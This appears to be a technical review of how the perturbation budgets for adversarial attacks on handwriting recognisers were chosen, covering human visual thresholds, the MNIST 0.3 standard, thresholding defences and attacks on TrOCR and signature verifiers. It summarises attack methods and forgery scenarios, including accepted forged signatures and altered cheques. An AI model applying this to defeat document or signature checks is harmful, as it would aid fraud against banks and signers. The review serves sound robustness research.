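Transcription is the natural test of whether an altered image keeps its meaning. One group of readers transcribes the original and another transcribes the altered image, so that nobody remembers the text from the other version. The researcher then compares the transcriptions, for example by character error rate (CER). The baseline is how much readers disagree about unaltered handwriting. Song and Shmatikov describe their altered images of printed text as keeping the same meaning for a human reader, which does not require the changes to be invisible.

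Context can hide a failure in such a test. A reader who knows Asimov's law may write "may not injure" even if the last letter of "not" is unclear. The other digits in an account number don't help a reader choose between a 3 and a 5, so single characters and numbers are a stricter test than sentences.

Lopes, Tavares and Mendonça (2025), in *Contrast affects stimulus detection in natural scenes*, added brief events to natural videos and found that people needed less contrast to detect an event than to perceive its shape correctly. If the same is true of still pages, readers can see some marks that are too faint to be read as part of a letter.

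### What the eye can pick up

Contrast is the difference in light between a mark and its background, divided by the light from the background. The contrast threshold is the lowest contrast that a person detects at a set rate on a plain background, and contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by that threshold. A threshold of 0.5% gives a sensitivity of 200.

Sensitivity depends on how fine the pattern is, or its spatial frequency, which is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements from 18 studies into one model. For grey patterns, sensitivity is highest at middle frequencies and lower for broad gradients and very fine detail. It rises with the area of the pattern, up to a limit, so a haze over a whole page is easier to see than the same haze over one word.

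The number of cycles per degree in a pixel pattern depends on viewing distance. At 40 centimetres, one degree covers about 7 millimetres of paper, or 82 pixels of a 300 dots per inch scan printed at its original size. The finest pattern, alternating light and dark pixels, then has 41 cycles per degree. Most of the studies in the model stop at about 30, and the eye picks up very little beyond that. On a typical desktop monitor viewed from 60 centimetres, with each scan pixel shown as one screen pixel, the same pattern has about 20 cycles per degree. At fourfold magnification it has about 5, close to the frequency people see best.

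An attack on a recogniser that shrinks its input can produce coarser patterns than that. If the program shrinks a line from 1,920 pixels wide to 384, each input pixel covers five scan pixels. Noise that alternates from one input pixel to the next, when enlarged to the scan's size, repeats every ten pixels. On paper, that is about 8 cycles per degree, which is much easier to see. So a judgement of visibility made from a printed figure holds only for the size of that figure.

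Visibility also depends on the display and the light. In dim light, sensitivity rises with the square root of the light that reaches the eye. In bright light it levels off, so the smallest percentage change people can detect stays roughly constant (Weber's law). Ashraf and colleagues also note that sensitivity falls with age, at short viewing distances where the eye focuses less accurately, and when the area around the pattern differs from it in brightness.

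### Blank paper and ink

Small changes are hard to hide on blank paper. Most displays produce light in proportion to the grey level raised to a power of about 2.2, so for paper at grey level 230, a change of one grey level changes the light by about 1%, and a change of 8 levels changes it by nearly 8%. In one experiment, Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler made a striped patch clearly visible on plain grey with a contrast of 4%, using stripes of 4 cycles per degree. A haze of 8 grey levels with a similar grain would be obvious on clean paper, but a haze as fine as single pixels would be harder to see, because much of its contrast would be at frequencies that the eye barely picks up.

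The same 8 grey levels make a much smaller difference on ink. Raising a stroke from 50 to 58 adds light equal to about 1.3% of what the paper gives off. The reader's eye is also less sensitive to the change because the stroke is narrow and has bright paper on both sides. Enlarging the stroke until it fills the view removes most of the paper's effect, and the change is easier to see because it is nearly 40% of the ink's own light.

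The content of the page can also hide a change, an effect vision scientists call masking. Earlier work that Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler build on found that the threshold for a target on patches of natural photographs is proportional to the product of the background's brightness, its contrast and its similarity to the target, so doubling the contrast doubles the threshold. In the 2023 experiment, three people looked at each patch for a quarter of a second, and their thresholds were again higher when the background had a grain similar to the target's. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* describes a forced-choice test in which the change was a patch of artificial texture blended into a photograph. Whether people could pick out the altered photograph depended on whether that part of the original already looked like texture.

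A background pattern masks a change only where the two overlap. For a given overall brightness and contrast, a target is easier to see if the background varies a lot within the target's area, presumably because some of the target falls on a fairly uniform part. Handwriting is an extreme case because the edge of a stroke can hide a good deal, but a haze that spreads a few pixels beyond it lies on plain paper.

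The grain, stains and ruled lines of real paper, and ink showing through from the back, help hide small changes to an image. Such changes are easier to notice in datasets with a uniform background, such as MNIST. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) makes the same point about sketches, which have no background texture.

Budgets from work on photographs should be applied to handwriting with care. A photograph has texture over much of its area, but most of a handwritten page is blank, so the same budget will probably show more. Even for photographs, where 8 grey levels is a common choice, some researchers have stopped calling a change of that size invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes it as small but makes "no claim of invisibility", because people can see it in a minority of the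 images on close inspection. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, also avoids the word "imperceptible" for it.

### Who reads, and with what to hand

Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether a person can tell two images apart also depends on how much time they have and whether they have a reason to look. Three readers of handwriting differ a lot in both respects.

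A bank clerk may spend only a few seconds on a cheque and has no clean copy to compare it with. But the clerk can check the amount in words against the amount in figures, and perhaps the signature against one on file. A change has to look unsuspicious to the clerk, who is used to blots and poor scans. If the change leaves the amount readable, the clerk will read the correct amount, which works against the attacker.

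An archivist can often compare a scan with the original paper page. This differs from a forced choice between two image files because the scanner has already changed the brightness and colour. The archivist would not notice an even darkening, or an added stain on a page from a register full of stains. In a collection of thousands of pages, nobody will compare most of the scans with their originals.

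A forensic document examiner looks for tampering and has tools to find it. Suppose the paper in a scan lies between grey levels 220 and 240. Stretching that range to cover 0 to 255 multiplies every difference by almost 13, so a haze of 2 grey levels becomes one of about 25. If the examiner also has the original file, subtracting one from the other reveals any change, however small the norm budget, down to a single grey level in a single pixel.

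In many systems, no person looks at the image. Borji questions the requirement that changes be imperceptible, since nobody can inspect every input to a service that runs at scale. Borji would count any altered image as adversarial, whether or not the change is visible, if the true label stays the same and the model gets it wrong. For handwriting, the only remaining limit on the change is that it must preserve the meaning of the writing, at least until a dispute makes somebody look at the page.

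### Do attackers need to hide?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research on defences rests on a threat that hardly exists. They found much the same rules in well over fifty papers, where the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small norm budget. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and did not find a convincing one.

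Some attackers don't need their changes to an image to be imperceptible. People who stream a boxing match illegally crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers design images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras would do better to overexpose the number plate with a spray than to make the software misread it, because a misreading may bring in a human reviewer, who will read the plate correctly.

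They also discuss cheques, which other researchers had offered as a motive for small changes. An attacker might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount than the one written. But when a teller looks at the stored image, the amount will not match the transaction, and the bank will reverse it sooner than it would an ordinary forgery, which also deceives the teller. An ordinary forgery may therefore serve the attacker better. The "may now" example has the same weakness, because anybody who goes back to the image will read "may not". Such an attack succeeds only if the harm is done before somebody checks the image, or if nobody does.

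Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less visible change can help an attacker, who may go unnoticed for longer or find it easier to deny the attack. But they argue that this is not a requirement, since an attacker who cannot make an undetectable change can use a visible one or choose a different document.

Two attacks on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity changes of 0.3 show what the narrow rules miss. The first changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from the strokes, by any amount, and the network got every digit wrong. The second drew a line at a random angle across the image, and it succeeded in a median of six tries with no knowledge of the network. The background attack is fairly convincing because the strokes stay as they were. The lines are harder to judge because a line can pass for a pen stroke, and only a transcription test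 would show whether people still read the same number.

The main reply is that the narrow test is useful even if its attacker is unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues agree that norm budgets do not match real threats well. Resisting small changes does not show that a system will resist realistic ones. But they think a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer limits, who can make the small changes too. A norm also gives researchers a precise question with an answer they can check.

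Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call resistance to norm-bounded changes a minimal requirement for systems where security matters. They doubt that anyone can write a general rule for when two images mean the same thing. A second neural network could judge this, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. *Position* (2025), a paper about attacks on language models, calls the norm-bounded problem a "toy" but says it remains largely unsolved.

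The reply is strong for someone who uploads an image file and controls every pixel. It is weaker for someone who hands over a sheet of paper, because a pen or printer cannot reliably make changes of a few grey levels, and a scanner may not pick them up. The ballot study has direct evidence of this. With an L-infinity budget of 16 grey levels, Kamal and colleagues made two of their networks misread every test image in digital form. After they printed, scanned and denoised the images, both networks read every one correctly. An L1 attack of a size the experts had also accepted still cut the accuracy of one of the two to 70.8%, so printing does not stop every small change.

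Song and Shmatikov had similar trouble with printed words. Changes large enough to survive printing generally made Tesseract reject the image as too noisy, although they got one altered word through the printer and scanner. An attacker who works on paper therefore has good reason to use visible marks that look like blots, creases or careless writing.

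## How the standard budgets for handwritten digits were chosen

Most work on MNIST uses an L-infinity budget of 0.3, an L2 budget of 1.5 or 2, or both. These values come from the size of the changes that early attacks needed, the size that one network could learn to resist, and the fact that the digits are almost black and white. The papers behind these values did not derive them from tests with human readers.

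### Distortion before budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set no budget. They searched for the smallest perturbation, by L2 norm, that made a network give a chosen wrong answer while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. For each network they reported the average distortion as an RMSE on a scale from 0 to 1. Across six MNIST classifiers it ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, or about 15 to 36 grey levels. Multiplying by 28 gives L2 norms of 1.6 to 3.9. The largest figure came from a deliberately restricted linear classifier that misread a fifth of the clean test digits. For the two most accurate networks, the averages were 1.6 and 1.8.

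For AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, the average distortion was 0.0065, which is less than two grey levels. Fooling even the most fragile digit classifier took about nine times as much. Szegedy and colleagues nevertheless described the altered images as hard to tell from the originals for all the networks they studied. That description fits the photographs better than the digits, since a distortion of 15 grey levels is visible on a blank background. Tanay and Griffin later drew the same contrast, finding the changes that fool linear classifiers on MNIST very perceptible. They used enlarged digits to show that low resolution was not the reason these changes were so visible.

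### From sensor precision to a quarter of the scale

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first argument for a particular limit. Image files store only whole grey levels, so a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel moves by less than one level. This argument leads naturally to an L-infinity limit because that norm, like rounding, treats each pixel separately. For photographs, they used a budget of about one grey level.

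"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a budget of 0.25 for MNIST, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. That is nearly 64 grey levels, which is too large to justify by the precision of a sensor. A footnote gives a different reason. Each MNIST pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should cope with changes "within a range of width 0.5". A change of up to 0.25 in either direction spans exactly that width. The footnote adds that people can read such images without difficulty, but the paper reports no test of this.

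One argument is that a change smaller than the file can store disappears on saving, so nobody can detect it. The other, in the footnote, is only that people can still read the digit after a change of 64 grey levels, which is easy to see.

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on digits altered with the same budget of 0.25, which cut its error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Tanay and Griffin called the choice of L-infinity "reasonable but arbitrary".

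### Matching one norm to another

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, were more explicit about the purpose of a budget. They start from the set of images around an original that a human observer would put in the same class, and try to describe that set with a norm and a limit. The budget is therefore meant to preserve the image's meaning. In their reading, Szegedy and colleagues treated an RMSE of up to about 0.1 as safe, which is an L2 norm of about 2.8 on a digit.

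For their own experiments on two-class problems, they measured the L2 distance from each training image to the nearest image of the other class and set the limit at a tenth of the average distance. This limit at least depends on the data, though the choice of a tenth is a convention.

They accept that an L-infinity limit of about 0.1 rules out changes of class on images that are "essentially binary", such as MNIST digits. They also examine a comparison by Goodfellow, who found a 3 and a 7 within an L2 distance of 3.96 of each other. An L2 budget of that size is clearly too large, since it lets the attacker replace one digit with the other. A change with the same L2 norm, spread evenly over the 784 pixels, alters each pixel by 3.96 / 28, or about 0.14, and an L-infinity budget of 0.14 blocks the swap. Goodfellow concluded that L-infinity was the better norm.

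Fawzi and colleagues thought this unfair to L2, because the L2 budget allows vastly more changes and was bound to contain more bad examples. They proposed matching the two regions by volume. In n dimensions, the perturbations within an L-infinity budget of ε fill a cube of volume (2ε)ⁿ. For large n, those within an L2 budget of r fill a ball of volume close to (2πe/n)^(n/2) · rⁿ. The volumes are equal when

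r = ε · √n · √(2 / (πe)) ≈ 0.48 · ε · √n

For r = 3.96 and n = 784, this gives an ε of about 0.3. They expected that even this larger budget might keep MNIST images from changing class, and thought L-infinity was probably the better norm for such images.

The 0.3 budget was in print for MNIST two years before it became the standard, although there is no evidence that later researchers took it from this calculation. By the same formula, the usual L-infinity and L2 budgets cover very different volumes. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 has the same volume as an L2 budget of about 4.1, while the usual L2 budgets of 1.5 and 2 correspond to L-infinity budgets of only 0.11 and 0.15.

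### How 0.3 became the standard

Mądry and colleagues wanted the allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity between images". They adopted the L-infinity norm as a natural choice that others had already studied, and called better notions of similarity an important subject for later work. They trained and tested on MNIST at 0.3 without giving a reason for the number. They did recognise an upper limit of 0.5, beyond which an attacker can turn any digit uniform grey, and criticised an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at 0.7.

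They also published their network and invited other researchers to attack it. The challenge rules limited each pixel's change to 0.3, so anyone who wanted a comparable result had to use 0.3 too.

The training method may have favoured 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the same network with ten different budgets. When attacked at the budget used in training, the network was 95.5% accurate at 0.1, 92.7% at 0.2 and 91.1% at 0.3. At 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% on both clean and altered digits. Of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set, 1,135 are ones, so the network had almost certainly learned to answer "1" every time.

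Sharma and Chen considered the failure of training at budgets above 0.3 understandable, because such large changes are plainly visible. But changes of 0.3 are plainly visible too, so visibility cannot explain the failure. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same collapse at 0.3 when the network was too small, so the limit may lie in the network and the training method. Whatever the cause, 0.3 was about the largest budget at which their method worked.

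The L2 budgets have even less history behind them. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used 1.5 in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* and warned that any such threshold can bias a comparison. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) used 2, together with 10 for L1 and 0.3 for L-infinity.

Both L2 values are just above what it takes to fool an ordinary network. In Schott and colleagues' tests, a change with an L2 norm of 1.1 or less was enough to fool the network on half of the digits, and at 1.5 it classified only 8% correctly. Both values are also well below 4, the size at which Mądry and colleagues judged that people would misread some digits too. Budgets in this range are useful for testing because an undefended network fails on digits that people can still read. The changes may be easy to see, though, since an L2 norm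 of 1.5 spread evenly over the image moves every pixel by about 14 grey levels.

### The argument for 0.3

Nobody in this history sets out the case for 0.3 in full, but it can be put together from Goodfellow's footnote and later remarks on binary images:

1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white.
2. To read a digit, a person needs only to tell ink from paper.
3. A change of less than 0.5 cannot move a fully black or fully white pixel across the midpoint between them.
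4. So a digit altered within a budget of 0.3 still reads the same.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that in an average MNIST image more than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A budget of 0.3 can move only that 6% across the midpoint of 0.5.

Six per cent of the 784 pixels is about 47, however, which is nearly half the ink in an average digit (about 102 full pixels). Shrinking the original images also left the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, where changing them can alter a digit's shape. Suppose a 4 has a narrow gap at the top, and shrinking left a pixel in the gap at 0.4. Raising it by 0.2 takes it past the midpoint to the ink side, and the 4 begins to close into a 9. The attacker can do this only to digits that were already close to ambiguous, but some people do write such digits.

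The premise is even weaker for handwriting outside MNIST. If a scan shows pencil at grey level 150 on paper at 220, the two are 70 levels apart. A budget of 0.3 allows a change of 76 levels, so an attacker could make the pencil the same grey as the paper.

The second premise oversimplifies how people read. People judge a mark against its surroundings rather than against a fixed midpoint, which is why they can read faint pencil. A line at 0.3 on a blank background falls on the paper side of the midpoint, but a reader can see it and may take it for a pale stroke. An attacker who raises the right background pixels together can therefore sketch part of another digit. The real ink, at 0.7 or more, remains at least 0.4 brighter than the sketch, so most readers will probably still see the original digit. Pixel arithmetic cannot confirm this, and researchers have since asked people to relabel altered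 digits.

The third premise is simple arithmetic and holds for every pixel that is exactly 0 or 1. But it also holds for budgets of 0.25 or 0.49, so it cannot explain why the budget should be 0.3. More grey pixels can cross the midpoint as the budget grows, with no obvious cutoff.

If all three premises hold, the image keeps its meaning, but people may still notice the change. Sharma and Chen found the noise from a standard PGD attack obvious at 0.3. Schott and colleagues describe the smallest L2 changes that fool Mądry and colleagues' network as clearly visible but meaningless to people. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for a widely used attack library, states that with a larger ε an attack fools the model more often but is easier for a person to detect.

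The election experts in Kamal and colleagues' ballot study accepted only 16 grey levels, about a fifth of the MNIST budget.

### Why photographs get a much smaller budget

The usual L-infinity budget for photographs is 8 grey levels, often written as 8/255. Photographs have no midpoint that separates two kinds of pixel, and much of what they show depends on small differences between intermediate values. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the problem with simple pictures of a basketball, a football and an umbrella in black, white and a very light grey. Any two of the pictures differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel. An L-infinity budget of 0.11 would let an attacker replace the basketball with the umbrella, but an L2 budget whose ball has the same volume would not.

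The L2 budgets differ too. Pintor and colleagues list results at 1.5 for MNIST and 0.5 for the CIFAR10 photographs. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR10 image, a norm of 0.5 is an RMSE of about 2 grey levels, compared with about 14 for a norm of 1.5 on an MNIST digit.

Digits are easier to defend even with their larger budget. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR10 kept 45.8% accuracy at 8/255, about half of what their MNIST network kept at 0.3. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared the two datasets using the same three network designs. The MNIST networks were more robust at every stage of training examined, except at the very start for one design. The type of image therefore accounts for part of the gap, and for digits much of the explanation is that nearly binary pixels allow a shortcut.

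### Meeting the budget by thresholding

Mądry and colleagues looked inside their MNIST network to see how it resisted attack. The first layer had 32 filters, small grids of weights that the network slides over the image. The trained network used only three of them, and each of the three had a single weight that was not zero. Such a filter does not look for edges or curves. It takes one pixel value x and returns

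max(0, αx − β)

where α and β are constants that the network learned. Take α = 1 and β = 0.35. A blank pixel gives 0, and after an attacker has raised it by 0.3 it still gives 0. The filter has erased the attack on the background, which is most of the image.

Removing changes to ink takes a second step, because a pixel lowered from 1 to 0.7 still gives a smaller output after thresholding. The network has three copies of the image with different thresholds, and later layers can combine them. If one copy has a threshold of 0.4 and another a threshold of 0.6, subtracting the second from the first gives 0 for every pixel below 0.4 and 0.2 for every pixel above 0.6, so full ink and weakened ink give the same value. It is unclear whether the trained network does exactly this, but thresholds make it easy.

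Mądry and colleagues point out that nobody programmed the filters, which emerged from training on altered digits. When they built similar features into a network by hand and skipped that training, the network misclassified every test digit altered with PGD.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes an ordinary network that received binarised digits and was trained only on unaltered images. Under a multi-step white-box attack at 0.3, its error rate was at most 11.4%, close to the 10.7% of Mądry and colleagues' network under their strongest attack. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) added a thresholding layer to a network and came close to the best results of the time at a budget of 0.1. According to the paper, thresholding helps mainly when the data are already nearly binary.

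Using a wider set of attacks at 0.3, Schott and colleagues cut the accuracy of a network with binarised inputs to 64%. This lower figure is more plausible, because an attacker can still flip about 47 pixels. In the same tests, an ordinary network typically failed after nine freely chosen pixels were changed. The attacker of a binarised image can flip more pixels but cannot choose where they are.

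### Outside the L-infinity budget

Thresholding protects against small changes to many pixels but not against large changes to a few, because a pixel that goes from 0 to 1 crosses any threshold. Schott and colleagues tested this by attacking several classifiers, including two of their own, under three norms. Their two classifiers learn what images of each digit look like, then choose the digit whose description best accounts for a new image. One of them binarises the image first. The table gives the percentage of test digits that each classifier got right against the strongest combination of attacks.

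| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity 0.3 | L2 1.5 | L0 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| Network with binarised input | 98.5 | 64 | 3 | 38 |
| Nearest training image | 96.9 | 22 | 53 | 34 |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 98.8 | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| Schott and colleagues, plain | 99.0 | 8 | 80 | 78 |
| Schott and colleagues, binarised | 99.0 | 77 | 39 | 82 |

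Mądry and colleagues' network is the best of the six within the budget it was trained for, but the worst under L0, behind even the undefended network. Changing four pixels or fewer was enough to make it misclassify half of the digits. Under L2, it does worse than a program that looks up the most similar training image.

The ranking under L-infinity also depends on the budget. At 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' network beats the binarised classifier by 88% to 77%. But it misclassifies half of the digits by 0.34, while the binarised classifier still gets half right up to 0.44. The binarised classifier is therefore ahead at 0.35. This also shows that a classifier can withstand changes well above 0.3, where Sharma and Chen's retraining had failed.

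Schott and colleagues admit that gradients are hard to calculate for their classifiers, which may have given the classifiers an unfair advantage. To reduce this risk, they designed an attack specifically against their own method and also used attacks that need no gradients.

Mądry and colleagues tested their network with PGD under L2 and reported fairly good accuracy even at a norm of 4.5. When Schott and colleagues attacked it with gradient-based L2 methods at a norm of 1.5, its accuracy stayed at 88% or more. But it fell to 37% at the same norm under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's answers.

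*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* traces this to the thresholds. Suppose a blank pixel affects the output only when its value rises above 0.35. Raising it from 0 to 0.01 changes nothing, so the gradient for that pixel is zero, and PGD cannot use it to find that a rise to 0.6 would do great damage. This doesn't weaken an L-infinity attack limited to 0.3, which could never reach the threshold. An L2 attack could reach it, but the gradient doesn't show which pixels to change. Researchers call this gradient masking.

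An attack that does not use gradients avoids this problem. Schott and colleagues designed one for L0 that first adds black and white dots to the image until the classifier gets the digit wrong. It then restores the original pixels one at a time, keeping each change that leaves the answer wrong, until it can restore no more.

With attacks of this kind included, the 2019 paper found that a network trained at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 kept only 11.3% accuracy at an L2 norm of 2. An ordinary network kept 8.5%, so the training gave almost no protection outside its own norm. Networks trained against L-infinity, L1 and L2 changes together still learned thresholds and masked their gradients. Maini and colleagues found the same link between thresholds and gradient masking. Their own training method produced fewer thresholding filters, and the resulting network resisted gradient-free attacks better.

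Changes that no norm describes well also reduce accuracy. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* first rotated the digits by 20 degrees, which by itself caused errors on fewer than 5% of them. An L-infinity attack on the rotated digits then cut the accuracy of both Mądry and colleagues' network and the binarised network to 65%. Also flipping five random pixels reduced both accuracies to below 50%.

### Larger changes that look smaller

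Sharma and Chen questioned the rules of the public challenge from the other side. If 0.3 is meant to keep changes inconspicuous, changes that exceed it should look worse. They tested this with an attack that searches for the smallest value of

c · f(x + δ) + β · L1(δ) + L2(δ)²

Sharma and Chen used the elastic-net attack, which minimizes Carlini and Wagner's sum with an added L1 term. The weight of that term, β, controls how far the attack concentrates its changes on a few pixels. They calculated the changes on three ordinary networks and then tested the altered digits on Mądry and colleagues' network, without using its gradients.

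| Untargeted attack | Digits misread | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With L1 term, weaker setting | 39.9% | 19 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| With L1 term, stronger setting | 94.5% | 34 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| PGD | 99.9% | 271 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

At the same L-infinity norm of 0.8, PGD's changes totaled 14 times as much as those of the weaker L1 attack. These figures are averages over the successful attacks in a sample of 1,000 test digits. In the examples Sharma and Chen printed side by side, the L1 versions look much cleaner.

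Sharma and Chen chose a comparison that favours their attack, because PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.8 can erase a digit completely. The comparison with PGD at 0.3, the challenge's limit, is more informative. They found its noise obvious, and in the example they show, it failed to fool the network. They judged the noise by eye, from a few examples, but that is enough to show that L-infinity should not be the only measure, since a digit with a few bright dots can exceed the 0.3 limit and still look cleaner than one within it.

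The attack's stronger setting fooled the network on 94.5% of digits, but its average L2 norm was 4.2, more than the distance between Goodfellow's 3 and 7. Human readers may also have read some of those digits differently. The weaker setting stayed well below that norm but fooled the network on only two digits in five.

### Accuracy at 0.3

The resistance to L-infinity changes that Mądry and colleagues found is real, though narrow. Attacks within their budget have only slightly lowered the original accuracy of 89.3%. Schott and colleagues quote a 2018 attack that brought it to 88.79%, and in 2021 Pintor and colleagues reported 88.0% as the lowest accuracy that any evaluation had reached.

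Pintor and colleagues also list a stronger network, trained with a method called interval bound propagation, with a reported accuracy of 94.3% at a budget of 0.3. The method takes the range of values that the budget allows for each pixel and calculates the range of scores that could result. Training then pushes the score of the right digit above the others across that whole range. For L2, they list a network trained on L2 attacks, with a reported accuracy of 87.6% at a norm of 1.5, compared with 80% for the best classifier in Schott and colleagues' tests.

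Accuracy under attack can only fall as attacks improve. Certified accuracy is the share of digits for which a proof shows that no change within the budget, even one that no attack has found, can cause a misclassification. Ranges like those above can provide this proof if the lowest possible score for the right digit is higher than the highest possible score for any other digit.

Proofs tend to cover much smaller changes than attacks need. For their plain classifier, Schott and colleagues proved that altering the answer takes an L2 change of at least 0.69 on average, while their best attacks typically needed 2.3. The true limit lies between the two. Neither figure depends on what a reader would see.

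## Budgets used on handwritten lines, characters and signatures

Lines of handwriting and signatures have no standard budget like the 0.3 for MNIST. Researchers who attack them have mostly looked for small changes that work and then judged by eye whether the changes are visible. They report sizes in different units, but when converted to grey levels, the smallest successful changes are close to the smallest difference an image file can store.

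### Lines of handwriting

Beerens and Higham attacked TrOCR on the 1,861 lines of the official IAM test set. They chose the smallest of the three TrOCR models, partly because earlier research suggested that smaller models resist attacks better. For the untargeted test they ran FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method on each line, then rescaled each perturbation to a series of fixed sizes. The altered image is

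x + ε · (L2(x) / L2(δ)) · δ

Here ε is the L2 norm of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's L2 norm. Beerens and Higham tried 100 values of ε, from 0 to 0.0099.

To convert ε to grey levels, multiply it by the root-mean-square pixel value of the line. Assume that pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, as in the paper's description of the Carlini and Wagner attack, and that the paper is at grey level 230, with ink at 50 covering a tenth of the line. The root-mean-square value is then

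√(0.9 × 230² + 0.1 × 50²) ≈ 219 grey levels

The researchers show one line at several sizes. Its correct text, with some quotation marks left out, is "The Thetans, he said, are presumably here to".

| ε | RMSE in grey levels | TrOCR's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | Similar-looking words, such as "Rhetau" for "Thetans" and "one" for "are" |
| 0.01 | 2.2 | Different words, which still fit together loosely |
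| 0.1 | 22 | Part of the alphabet, then "k /" over and over |

The conversion to grey levels depends on the pixel scale and on whether the images are inverted. An ε of 0.003 would be about 0.3 grey levels instead of 0.7 if pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and about 0.2 if the images were inverted so that paper was near zero.

Carlini and Wagner's method did the most damage at small sizes, and DeepFool did the least at every size. The average character error rate (CER) passed 1 at a relative size below 0.01, or about two grey levels. FGSM overtook Carlini and Wagner's method only beyond that point, where TrOCR adds a lot of extra text. A transcription that bad is useless, but any reader will see that something went wrong.

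The targeted test is closer to what a forger would want. For each line, the researchers picked one token at random and tried to replace it with the token that TrOCR ranked tenth for that position. They counted a success only if the output exactly matched the altered sentence. Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded on 25.7% of the lines (about 480), compared with 8.5% for FGSM and 8.4% for a third method based on a linear approximation of the network.

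The successful changes from Carlini and Wagner's method had relative sizes close to 0.003, or about 0.7 grey levels. They could perhaps have been smaller. The method started from a random change to every pixel, and Beerens and Higham found that this starting change had to be fairly large for the method to succeed often, but that the method was poor at shrinking it afterwards. They accepted the larger size because they could not see the change in their example.

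That example is the evidence that the changes are invisible. The researchers printed one line at several sizes and described the changes as essentially invisible for all but the largest. They also plotted the change at ε = 0.01 alone on a white background, where only a vague trace showed. The judgement is plausible for changes of 0.7 grey levels, since a full grey level alters the light from the paper by only about 1%. It is less certain at ε = 0.01, where a change of 2.2 grey levels has a contrast of about 2% on paper, half that of the stripes that Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler made clearly visible on plain grey. A reader who enlarged the line on a screen might see the change.

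### Signatures

Hafemann and colleagues measured their changes as RMSE in grey levels, on images of 150 by 220 pixels with the background set to zero. They used four collections of signatures from 350 people in all. For each person under attack, they took a genuine signature, a skilled forgery (an imitation of that person's signature) and a random forgery (another person's genuine signature). They kept only signatures that the systems had judged correctly before the attack.

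To convert their sizes to an L2 norm on a scale from 0 to 1, divide the RMSE by 255 and multiply by the square root of the 33,000 pixels:

1.35 / 255 × √33,000 ≈ 0.0053 × 181.7 ≈ 0.96

The table gives results for Carlini and Wagner's method when the attacker has full knowledge of the system. The ranges cover two kinds of classifier, both using features from a neural network called SigNet.

| Starting image | Attacker's aim | Success | RMSE, grey levels | L2, 0 to 1 scale |
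|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine signature | Rejection | 100% | 1.35–1.40 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Skilled forgery | Acceptance | 99–100% | 3.19–3.62 | 2.3–2.6 |
| Random forgery | Acceptance | 95–97% | 6.07–6.55 | 4.3–4.7 |

Making a verifier reject a genuine signature takes less than a quarter of the change needed to make it accept somebody else's. This is probably because almost any change can make a signature look less like its owner's, while acceptance requires moving the image towards one particular person's style. A skilled forgery is already closer to that style and needs about half as much change as a random one.

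An average over 33,000 pixels also doesn't show how strong the changes are where they occur. If an attack alters only 5% of the pixels, mostly around the strokes, an RMSE of 1.35 means changes of about 6 grey levels in those pixels, and an RMSE of 6.07 means about 27. On a background with no grain, specks that differ from it by 27 grey levels are easy to see.

Hafemann and colleagues reached the same conclusion by looking at their images. They report that attacks meant to get a forgery accepted need noise that is in most cases "no longer 'imperceptible'", unlike the changes that fool networks on photographs. Their example of an accepted random forgery has an RMSE of 10.34 and visible noise. They did not test visibility with other viewers, but their judgment at least does not favor their own attack.

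Their comparison with photographs is less reliable. They cite an RMSE of 0.004 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and describe it as about a thousand times smaller than theirs. But Carlini and Wagner use pixel values from 0 to 1, where 0.004 is about one grey level. If the figure is on that scale, getting a genuine signature rejected takes about the same change per pixel as fooling the photograph classifier, and getting a random forgery accepted takes about six times as much.

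Clearing the background also affects how much an attack with a given budget changes the image. The researchers ran a one-step attack, an L2 version of FGSM, with a budget of 1,000 on the grey-level scale, equivalent to an RMSE of 5.5 over the image. The successful attacks on genuine signatures had an average RMSE of only about 4.05, so nearly half of the change was lost in squared terms. This is probably because background pixels start at zero and clipping cancels any decrease.

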